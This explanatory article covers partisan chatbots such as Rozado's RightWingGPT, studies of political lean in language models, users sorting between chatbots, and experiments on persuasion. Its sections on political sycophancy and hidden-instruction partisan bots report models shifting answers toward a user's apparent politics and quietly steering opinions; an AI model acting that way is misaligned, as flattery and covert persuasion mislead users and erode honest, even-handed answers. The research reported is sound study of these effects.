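# Partisan chatbots such as RightWingGPT: polarization or pluralism?

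## What did David Rozado build, and what bias was he answering?

RightWingGPT is a language model that the data scientist David Rozado retrained in early 2023 to give conservative answers to political questions. Rozado, then at Te Pūkenga, a New Zealand institute of technology, had found that OpenAI's ChatGPT tended to answer such questions from the left, and he wanted to show how cheaply someone could build its opposite. He later made a new right-wing version, a left-wing counterpart and a model meant to reconcile the two sides. The left-wing and right-wing models are partisan chatbots, which answer from one political side because their makers fine-tuned them, gave them hidden instructions or restricted their sources.

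Rozado used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing large language model on a small set of chosen examples. The model has already learned to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text, which takes a lot of money and computing power. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers and leaves its command of language largely in place. Slashdot's *Researcher builds RightWingGPT to highlight potential bias in AI systems*, quoting The New York Times, compares this to layering a personality on top of the model.

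Rozado was worried about polarization, a word with two common meanings. Issue polarization is the distance between political groups' positions on policy. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other; Lazovich, in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, describes it as strong negative sentiment toward people with differing views. A country can have a lot of one and not much of the other. Pluralism is the idea that a society benefits from keeping many political outlooks in circulation. AI researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for work on making AI systems serve people whose values differ, and someone who shares that goal may welcome a conservative chatbot alongside a liberal one.

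### The lean in ChatGPT and other chatbots

Within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, David Rozado gave its January 9 version 15 political orientation tests, which are questionnaires, such as the Political Compass, that place respondents on one or more political scales. He typed every question into the chat window and entered ChatGPT's replies in the online form. He published the results in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Fourteen tests put ChatGPT on the left, and the Nolan Test rated it moderate. Its answers opposed the death penalty, for instance, and favored a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. Rozado objected in particular to ChatGPT giving left-leaning answers while mostly claiming, when asked directly, to have no political views.

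Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, automated this manual procedure and extended it from one chatbot to 24, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama 2. Each chatbot took 11 tests ten times, for a total of 2,640 sittings. A script sent each question separately, with no memory of the previous ones, and added randomly chosen neutral phrases that pressed the model to pick one of the allowed answers. Another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then matched the reply to an allowed answer. On a sample of 119 replies, its matching agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time. If a reply fitted none of the allowed answers, the script asked again, up to ten times. This happened often with some chatbots. About a third of GPT-4's replies were invalid, mostly because it disclaimed any political preference, so some of its recorded answers came after it had already declined to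 answer.

The results were mostly similar to those from 2023. The Political Compass scores economic and social views from −10 to +10, and the 24 chatbots averaged −3.69 (left-wing) on the economic axis and −4.19 (libertarian) on the social axis. The Nolan Test was the exception and classified most of them as centrist. It had also given the only moderate result a year earlier, so the discrepancy probably comes from the test and not from any particular chatbot. Rozado takes it as a reason to examine the validity of such tests in general more closely.

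The source of the lean is much less clear, and Rozado calls his evidence on it inconclusive. He also tested five base models, which have been trained to predict the next word but not yet to hold a conversation. They scored close to the political center, which would suggest that the companies' later training adds the lean if the scores were reliable. But the scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated test-taker choosing answers at random. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, and the automated matching agreed with Rozado's reading only 56% of the time. He thinks the models scored near the center because their incoherent answers canceled out, not because they were consistently moderate. He doesn't accuse the companies of adding the lean on purpose. Instructions to the people who rate answers, prevailing cultural norms, or training new chatbots on text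 that ChatGPT wrote could each have contributed.

### How Rozado made RightWingGPT

Rozado started with Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family that shares a recent common ancestor with ChatGPT. OpenAI let customers fine-tune Davinci through its API, the interface programmers use to send data and requests to the company's models.

Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), an economics blog's post quoting Rozado's announcement, lists the views he intended the chatbot to express: social conservatism, low taxes and light regulation, military interventionism, reflexive patriotism, and a willingness to trade some civil liberties for protection against crime and terrorism. He picked this combination to mirror ChatGPT. On a chart with economics on the horizontal axis and social questions on the vertical, he imagined folding the paper along the diagonal y = −x, so that a point at (x, y) lands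 on (−y, −x). A chatbot at −4 on economics and −5 on social questions would be mirrored at +5 on economics and +4 on social questions, in the right-authoritarian corner. The target therefore depended on ChatGPT's position, and only loosely on the views of conservative voters.

Rozado then curated the example answers by hand, drawing in part on conservative intellectuals such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. His two accounts both report 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political orientation tests, but they differ on the number of long-form answers to political questions. The Manhattan Institute brief gives 224, while his blog post, as quoted in *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread from the same period, gives 489. Neither text explains the difference.

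Because he had only a few hundred examples, Rozado had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rephrase them. According to the blog post, this produced 5,282 pairs of prompt and answer, about six for every original by the post's own counts. The rephrasing varied the wording but added no new political content. Rozado then fine-tuned Davinci on the enlarged set. The computing for trying out, training and testing the model cost less than $300.

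To check the result, Rozado gave RightWingGPT political orientation tests that he had not used in training, and it consistently scored right of center. He also let a few selected people talk to it in a private demonstration, and they all agreed that it leaned right. The demonstration is weak evidence because the brief does not give the number of people or explain how he chose them. He never released the model to the public, but according to Slashdot he let The New York Times try it.

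### Three later models

In his 2024 paper, Rozado describes a second round of models, built on gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer OpenAI model. He trained them mostly on published prose instead of a few hundred curated answers, and added replies that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote from the desired point of view. He trained each model for two passes over its material.

| Model | Human-written sources | Snippets | Tokens |
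|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*; books by Bill McKibben, Joseph Stiglitz and others | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*; books by Roger Scruton, Thomas Sowell and others | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution; Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

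Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT* presents the project as a collaboration between Rozado and a political philosopher who wanted to bridge political divisions. The left and right models were trained on closely matched material, in snippets of a little over 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. DepolarizingGPT was trained on fewer and much longer snippets, about 1,200 tokens on average, from a single think tank and one author's book, plus synthetic answers that followed the same principles. The model that was supposed to integrate left and right therefore learned how to do it from one school of thought, which matters for whether its approach could serve as an example of even-handedness.

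On the tests, RightWingGPT moved right, LeftWingGPT moved left, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the center on average, as Rozado had intended. In his reading, DepolarizingGPT got there by giving consistently moderate answers, while the base models gave contradictory answers that canceled out. This time the public could use all three models through a website.

The first RightWingGPT cost a few hundred dollars, a figure people often repeat for partisan chatbots in general. *How Chatbots became Political* puts the training cost of the later left and right models at about $2,000 in total. That is still a trivial sum for a party, a campaign or a wealthy hobbyist, so the higher figure barely weakens Rozado's argument.

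Other researchers soon did something similar without OpenAI's service. PoliTune, a project at Brown University, fine-tuned open models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. According to Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024), the team trained the right-leaning versions on posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and the left-leaning ones on a collection of political Reddit discussions. The team measured the shift with the Political Compass and by having a GPT model score the answers from strongly left to strongly right. The main difference is that OpenAI could refuse to fine-tune a partisan model on its own servers, but no one can refuse a person who has already downloaded an open model's parameters.

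### Compass or spinning arrow?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that questionnaires are a poor way to find out a language model's politics. They said that a model's answers vary when someone asks the same or a similar question again, and that the tests force the model to pick from a fixed list of answers, which chatbot users hardly ever do.

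To answer the first complaint, Rozado measured how much the scores varied. For each model and test, he divided the standard deviation of the ten scores by their mean. The median across all models was 8.03%, even though the wording around the questions changed between sittings. He argues that scores this consistent are not arbitrary. That seems right, but it only shows that the forced answers are stable. A chatbot could pick "agree" from a list ten times out of ten and still write a balanced essay when asked an open question. Rozado concedes that this second complaint is more valid.

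The doubt about questionnaires also applies to Rozado's own models, because he used the same kind of test to show that their politics had shifted. The first RightWingGPT is more open to this doubt, since well over a third of its original training examples were answers to political questionnaires, and questionnaires were also the main way it was judged. Using different tests for the check guards against simple memorization, but the model may still have learned to answer questionnaires like a conservative while changing less in ordinary conversation.

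Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, partly settled this by looking at free text. He asked 20 conversational models, six base models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT to write policy recommendations for the United States and comments on 290 public figures. He measured the text in three ways and kept the questionnaires as a fourth measure.

The most original of the three compares vocabulary. Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases from the record of Congress that Democrats use far more than Republicans ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and 1,000 with the opposite pattern ("balanced budget", "illegal immigrants"). He then compared each model's use of these phrases with each party's, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are. The score is the divergence from Democrats minus the divergence from Republicans, so a negative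 score means the model's use of the phrases is closer to the Democrats'. To validate the method, he applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' politics.

For the other two measures, a language model, gpt-4o-mini, labeled the policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and the comments on public figures as positive, neutral or negative. All the conversational models wrote more like Democrats, all tended to recommend mostly left-leaning policies, and they generally wrote more warmly about left-of-center figures. The labels may be biased, because gpt-4o-mini is closely related to GPT-4o, which ranked near the most biased end, but the vocabulary measure didn't use those labels and also showed a left lean. The base models, which the questionnaires had put in the center, leaned mildly left on all three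 free-text measures, which suggests that some of the lean exists before the companies' later training.

LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT leaned as intended on every measure, and their combined scores were more extreme than any other model's. So the fine-tuning changed how they write as well as how they answer multiple-choice questions. But while LeftWingGPT used many more Democratic phrases, RightWingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more. Rozado suggests that Republican phrases may be rarer in everyday English, but he leaves the question open.

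### Measured bias in 2026

Most tests still find a lean to the left. In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six leading models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers and that even Grok and Gab's Arya, which have a conservative image, leaned left more often than not. By contrast, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. A Danish team found a similar pattern when it ran popular models through a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 general election. The models favored certain centrist or left-of-center parties, as University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports.

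Another approach is to let users judge. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Perceived slant is not the same as bias, since a correct answer can strike a reader as partisan. But it may matter more for Rozado's warning, because people leave a chatbot over what they perceive. However, *AI's Political Architecture*, a post about research on how Americans see AI bias, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies meant to show that their models are not ideologically biased.

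In October 2026, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in the American midterm elections and told them to name one candidate without hedging. TechCrunch reported on October 24 that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that the two agreed in fewer than a tenth of nearly 500 races. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

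Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) oversimplify the result, because their percentages count answers rather than races and leave out refusals. 林's Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) goes through Convovo's public data. The main sample covered 479 races, and each model gave three responses per race, for a total of 1,437. GPT refused 313 times and named a Democrat 1,082 times, or in 75% of all its responses, including refusals. Grok refused 375 times and named a Republican 952 times, or in 66%.

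The results also depend on the setting. Convovo used the developer interface with web search on, but the ChatGPT and Grok consumer apps both declined to answer the same question. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, did not respond in time. Search probably explains part of Grok's preference. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. In a follow-up without search, where the question listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because Convovo changed both the search setting and the question, the follow-up cannot isolate the effect of search.

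Grok's left-leaning result in June and right-leaning result in October came from different kinds of tests, so they don't establish that it moved to the right. The June test covered political issues, while the October test required a choice between candidates after a web search, and a chatbot can lean left on the first and right on the second. The October result does show that two major companies' models can point voters in opposite directions when forced to choose. Rozado had expected that kind of divergence.

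### The forecast

In the 2023 brief, Rozado warned that when a widely used chatbot shows a clear political lean, people who do not share its politics leave for a friendlier one. In his account, people of different politics then end up using different chatbots (political sorting), the friendlier chatbot becomes an echo chamber that mostly returns the views its users already hold, and society polarizes further. An article in UnHerd repeated the warning.

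Rozado's experiments show that a chatbot with a visible lean existed and that almost anyone could afford to build a rival. They involved no users apart from the handful in the private demonstration, so his claims about which users would leave, where they would go and how their opinions would change are predictions. He bases them on confirmation bias, people's preference for information that fits what they already believe. By 2025 he was making a more conditional forecast, that ideologically diverse chatbots could deepen polarization if users gravitate to the ones that reinforce their beliefs.

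The same 2025 report describes a danger in the opposite situation, where all the major chatbots keep leaning the same way. Opinion might become more uniform, or the public might divide into people who trust AI and people who regard it as a tool of manipulation. The second outcome would be a split along political lines without any partisan chatbots. This makes the 2023 chain harder to test, since a country could polarize over AI by either route. Rozado also never specifies whether he means issue or affective polarization. The last link in the chain depends on which he means, because a chatbot that hardens its users' views on taxes need not make them dislike people who vote the other way.

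## Do people end up with chatbots that agree with them?

Rozado's forecast depends on people choosing chatbots based on politics. Several research teams have observed people making this choice and found that political identity predicts it, though less neatly than the forecast implies. A mainstream chatbot can also adjust its answers to the user, who then doesn't have to switch chatbots to find agreement.

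### Which chatbot people pick

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same model, GPT 5.1. They gave each bot a hidden instruction to reflect a left-leaning or right-leaning outlook and limited its web search to news outlets from that side. They then let 293 American adults pick one of the two to check eight political headlines. The menu listed sample outlets for each bot, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't label either bot liberal or conservative.

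Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left bot, which drew on left-leaning outlets. Most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right bot, but more than a third chose the left one. Most moderates (75.4%) also chose the left bot, though they had no neutral option. People had little to base their choice on except the politics of the sources. Outside an experiment, price, quality and habit matter too, so these figures probably overstate how strongly people sort themselves by politics.

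Picking the politically friendlier bot made little difference to what people believed about the headlines. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the bot checked it, and another 412 people did the same with both bots in turn. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by 0.93 points among people who used both bots and by 1.09 among those who chose one. When it correctly rejected a false headline, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points, respectively. These results mostly held whether or not the bot shared the user's politics. The one exception was that, among people who used both bots, trust in true headlines favoring the other side rose less after a check by a bot that seemed politically distant than by one that seemed moderate.

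People also followed the bots when they were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about a full point when the bot called it false, and trust in a false headline rose by 0.45 or 0.27 points when the bot called it true. Such mistakes were fairly rare, since both bots labeled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, with the right-leaning bot slightly less accurate. But He and colleagues had told both bots to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. Someone building a partisan chatbot for real use could leave that instruction out, and users would probably still follow the bot when it was wrong.

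The political gap is smaller with real products than in the two-bot menu, where liberals and conservatives differed by 53 points. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, in which 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and later chose one in a task that paid for accurate answers. Some participants saw brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one.

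The gap widened when participants were paid for accuracy, although payment might have been expected to shrink it. Perhaps participants thought the system that shared their politics was also the accurate one. But the paid task came later, when they had seen more of each system, so the payment may not have caused the change. Participants also tended to repeat their choices, with 71% returning to a system they had preferred before. The paper's estimates imply a repeat rate of about 65% under neutral labels and 77% under brand names. Brand loyalty therefore explains some of the repetition, but people also returned to systems they couldn't name.

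The largest set of field data comes from X, where users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The people asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. The choice of bot mattered, because the two agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. In the paper's survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them, but knowing that a fact-check came from Perplexity did not divide them in this way.

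Grok's reputation, its owner and its place inside X probably attracted Republicans more than its answers did. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that when Americans rated political answers from the major models available by late summer 2025, they judged Grok's to be the most left-wing. Choosing a chatbot for those reasons is still political sorting, but it isn't quite what Rozado described, where people leave a chatbot because they dislike the slant of its replies.

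A party gap in usage can also have causes that aren't political. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, attribute partisan differences in AI adoption mostly to people's jobs and skills. They did not study which chatbot people choose, but the same caution applies to the data from X, because nobody assigned users to a bot at random.

In the research behind *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want a chatbot that keeps them in an echo chamber. But another post on the same blog, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, cites research suggesting that users prefer personalized chatbots that share their views, even though these leave them less informed. Both could be true, since people can object to bias in general and still enjoy being agreed with.

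### When users' ratings train the model

Companies keep training their models on feedback from users, and Törnberg and colleagues argue that this could strengthen mild political sorting among users. Suppose a company has no intention of building a RightWingGPT, but slightly more Republicans than Democrats use its chatbot. Training on users' ratings of its answers then moves the model a little to the right. The next users see a clearer difference between the available chatbots, more of them choose by politics, and the next round of ratings is more lopsided.

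To test the training step, the team made pairs of identical copies of three open models and gave the two copies in each pair feedback from different simulated audiences. One audience was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other was the reverse. For each of 500 survey questions, the base model wrote eight candidate answers. Each of 50 simulated users preferred the answer that Pew survey data showed was most popular in their party and rejected the least popular one. The team trained the copies with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give rejected ones.

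The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. On average, they chose different answers on 12.1% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of this difference may be noise, because two copies trained on the same audience might also have diverged, and the team didn't run that comparison. The direction of the difference is more convincing, because in all five runs for each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies also diverged on subjects the team had removed from the training questions, while the other two models' copies did so less consistently.

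The setup favors a large effect. Gentler training cut the divergence to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. A 90/10 audience is also much more lopsided than anything the choice experiment found. With two systems and equally large parties, a partisan gap of 19.9 points would split each system's audience roughly 60/40. The average user would then lean only a quarter as far from the center as in a 90/10 audience.

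To see what happens over many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Users tend to choose the model closest to their own position, and each model then moves according to this rule:

z(t+1) = z(t) + η[f(t) − z(t)] − λz(t)

Here z is the model's position, f is the average feedback from its current users, η is how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the center. With the main settings (η = 0.05, λ = 0.01), a model whose audience never changed would settle five-sixths of the way from the center to its users' average. If λ were raised to 0.05, it would settle halfway. In the simulation, the audiences did change, and small initial differences between the models grew. When the team shuffled the feedback so that it no longer came from each model's own users, most of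 that growth disappeared.

Whether real chatbots would drift apart depends on how sensitive users are to political fit. The choice experiment can't settle this, because its results fit a range of sensitivities, and the models separate at only some of them. The main simulation uses a value near the top of that range. Nobody has checked whether users notice the differences between the trained copies or would choose between them on that basis. The study also uses simulated feedback and fairly small models. Given these limits, it shows how such a spiral could work but not that one is under way.

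It also suggests a way to prevent this divergence. In a small test with an even smaller Qwen model, the team gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population. Divergence fell from 31.9% to 3.8%. Each condition ran only once, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the drop makes sense because both copies were learning from the same feedback by the end. A single company could do this with its own users. But if Republicans and Democrats use different companies' products, competitors would have to coordinate, and someone would have to decide whose preferences the shared feedback should represent.

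### One chatbot that agrees with everyone

A model can also learn from a divided audience by keeping track of who is asking and giving each side its own answer. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that identified each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, and Qwen on only 3% to 4%. A chatbot like this would give people less reason to leave for a partisan competitor, but they could still end up with one that repeats their own views.

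Political sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's apparent politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains it as a result of training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them and models learn to give such answers.

*LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian benchmark, found that all 21 models it tested moved toward the user's political side. The models rated each statement in 56 pairs of opposing political statements in Portuguese, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The instructions either gave no information about the user or said that the user identified with the left or the right. Most models leaned left without information about the user, and the great majority of models ended up on the right when the instructions described the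 user as right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security and smaller on corruption and democratic institutions.

A small shift on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a model is independent. Llama 3.1 8B was among the most stable models, but it agreed with more than 90% of the statements regardless of who was asking. A model that agrees with both opposing statements in a pair scores near the middle of the scale and appears stable.

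Most models also moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. Soares and colleagues warn that the wording of the statements, which language models wrote, could explain this. Another possible explanation comes from Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), who argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person who seems to be asking. If a model already answers an anonymous questioner as it would a liberal, its answers have further to move when the user is identified as conservative. Some of the left lean in the questionnaires would then also be sycophancy.

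The effect looks much smaller in people's own ChatGPT accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from a Princeton audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension asked each participant's ChatGPT account election questions twice with memory on, which let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and twice with memory off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer but weren't shown which setting had produced it. Memory moved the answers toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both times with memory on.

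The two results are on different scales, so nobody can say how many times larger the Brazilian effect is. There is good reason to expect a large gap, though, because the Brazilian models were given only the user's political side, while ChatGPT had to infer it from earlier conversations that may not have revealed it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a political history. Repeating four political opinions up to ten times left nothing in memory, and ChatGPT saved something only after longer discussions. Its answers to other questions then changed, with more about "economy" and "local" for the conservative persona and more about "democracy" and "global" for the liberal one.

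How a chatbot can adapt to a user also depends on the form of its answer. A model that must choose from five ratings can only change its rating, while one that writes several paragraphs can cover both candidates and change what it emphasizes. The Princeton team found that the slant was mainly in emphasis, with no substantial change in sources or tone. For one Republican in Ohio, turning memory on changed an answer that favored the Democratic side into a balanced one, a change the user may not have noticed.

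The stronger behavior can still occur in ordinary use. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how the leader of the Convovo voting test later used simple prompts to get the ChatGPT and Grok apps to name candidates after all. Their picks largely matched the earlier ones. The Princeton figure covers only what memory adds, not what users reveal in the conversation itself, so it probably understates how much ChatGPT adapts overall. The Brazilian design, by contrast, probably overstates what most people encounter.

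### How the major assistants differ

Timoneda's audit covers some of this middle ground. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, reaching the commercial ones through their developer interfaces. The scripted user gives opinions on a topic over several turns without naming a party, then asks a question about it and presses twice for a direct answer. On abortion, two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that laid out both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

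| Assistant | Abortion answers refused | Average scores across types of user, when it took a position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 adapted most openly to users' politics. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. This result is also the most secure, because it would hold even if every refused answer had pointed the other way. The scores for DeepSeek, Mistral, Grok and Claude rest on far fewer answers. Claude differed mainly in whom it answered. It took a position in 35% of its replies to strong conservatives and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Those positions were sometimes liberal and sometimes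 conservative, so it didn't always agree with the conservatives it answered.

An assistant that declines the final question may still have leaned one way earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek declined to answer it about three-quarters of the time, but by then it had already responded to the user's opinions. Its last reply before the question averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

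All six assistants agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which Timoneda included as a topic with nothing at stake. None gave way to users sympathetic to Nazism. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral kept to the scientific consensus for everyone, while Gemma avoided taking a position with skeptics about half the time. Grok answered skeptics but took their side in roughly a quarter of those answers, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. So at least one major assistant adapts to its users on a factual question as well as on contested values.

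This behavior can change with an update. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 five months later. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives, but its average for strong liberals was between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed. A liberal who kept using Grok could have lost a chatbot that agreed with them, even though the overall average, with refusals counted as neutral, fell only from 5.10 to 4.72.

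## What does talking to a partisan chatbot do to people's views?

No published experiment appears to have measured how Rozado's three models affect the people who use them. Rozado tested how the models answer, not whether reading those answers changes people's opinions. DepolarizingGPT's makers explain in The Fulcrum that their website aims to reduce polarization by answering every prompt three times, from the left, from the right and from an "integrating" viewpoint. Even a study of that website would provide little evidence about Rozado's warning, because he was worried about people who hear from only one side, and the website's visitors see RightWingGPT's answer next to two others.

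The evidence therefore comes from similar bots that researchers made by giving a general-purpose model a hidden instruction to take a side. A bot prompted this way may argue better or worse than a fine-tuned one, but the user sees only the answers in either case.

### Opinions after a chat with a hidden partisan

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it might be biased. According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, the team told the liberal version to play a "radical left" Democrat and the conservative version to play a "radical right" Republican.

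In the first task, participants gave their opinions before and after the chat on two obscure issues, one that conservatives usually support (covenant marriage or international unilateralism) and one that liberals usually support (multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law). Most people used the bot like a search engine, and about 81% of first messages asked what the issue was. The team compared each group's change of opinion with that of people in the same party who had talked to the neutral bot.

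| User and bot | Issue conservatives usually support | Issue liberals usually support |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, liberal bot | **−0.85** | 0.01 |
| Democrat, conservative bot | **0.98** | **1.44** |
| Republican, liberal bot | **−0.79** | 0.20 |
| Republican, conservative bot | 0.19 | **1.42** |

Positive numbers mean a shift in the conservative direction, and bold marks statistically significant results. The numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, so they describe odds, not points on the opinion scale. For example, a coefficient of 0.98 means the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral bot.

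Bots from the user's own side moved opinions significantly in two of four cases, and bots from the other side did so in three of four. In the three cases without a significant effect, opinions may have had little room to move. Republicans probably supported the conservative issue already, and on the liberal issue even the neutral bot moved both parties to the left, so the liberal bot had little to add. Each combination of party and bot had only about 50 people, so the difference between two and three cases isn't evidence that bots from the other side persuade better. The results also don't support the statement in Fisher and colleagues' discussion that people shifted even more when the bot shared their politics.

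In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a budget to the bot, read its feedback, discussed it and then submitted a final version. Compared with the neutral bot, bots that shared the participant's politics significantly changed all eight budget lines (four for each party), and bots with opposing politics changed four of the eight. But the opposing bots produced the largest average changes from first to final budget. Democrats who talked to the conservative bot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal bot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

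The biased bots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. The conservative bot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about equity and vulnerable residents. A partisan newspaper can slant a story in a similar way by choosing which part to put first.

The effect of partisan chatbots on issue polarization depends on who talks to which bot. Suppose Democrats average 3 and Republicans 5 on a seven-point scale, and each bot moves its users half a point toward its side. If everyone uses their own side's bot, the averages become 2.5 and 5.5, and the gap grows from 2 points to 3. If everyone uses the other side's bot, the gap shrinks to 1. If both parties use the same bot, both averages move in the same direction and the gap stays at 2. Persuasive partisan chatbots therefore increase polarization when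 people choose their own side's bot, as most liberals and conservatives did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

### Leaning and arguing

Rozado's warning starts with a mainstream chatbot that leans left without being told to persuade anyone. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a lean is enough to change opinions. They asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants usually chatted with a model for three minutes before answering, but on some topics they answered without a chat. For each issue, the team chose models that its earlier tests had placed on the left or right. In some chats the models had hidden instructions to argue for that side, while in others the same models only had to stay on topic.

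Instructing the models to argue moved opinions about 10.6 percentage points further than letting them talk naturally. The estimated effect of natural conversation was −0.2 points, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to count as meaningful. A model can therefore score well to the left on a questionnaire and still leave its users' opinions largely unchanged.

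Not all the evidence agrees. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a *PNAS Nexus* study in which reading AI-written history summaries subtly shifted people's social and political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. The findings may differ because most people have heard the arguments about gun control many times but know much less about a given historical episode. Aldahoul and colleagues also measured the effect of only a single short chat. An effect too small to detect in three minutes could still add up for someone who asks the same assistant about politics every week.

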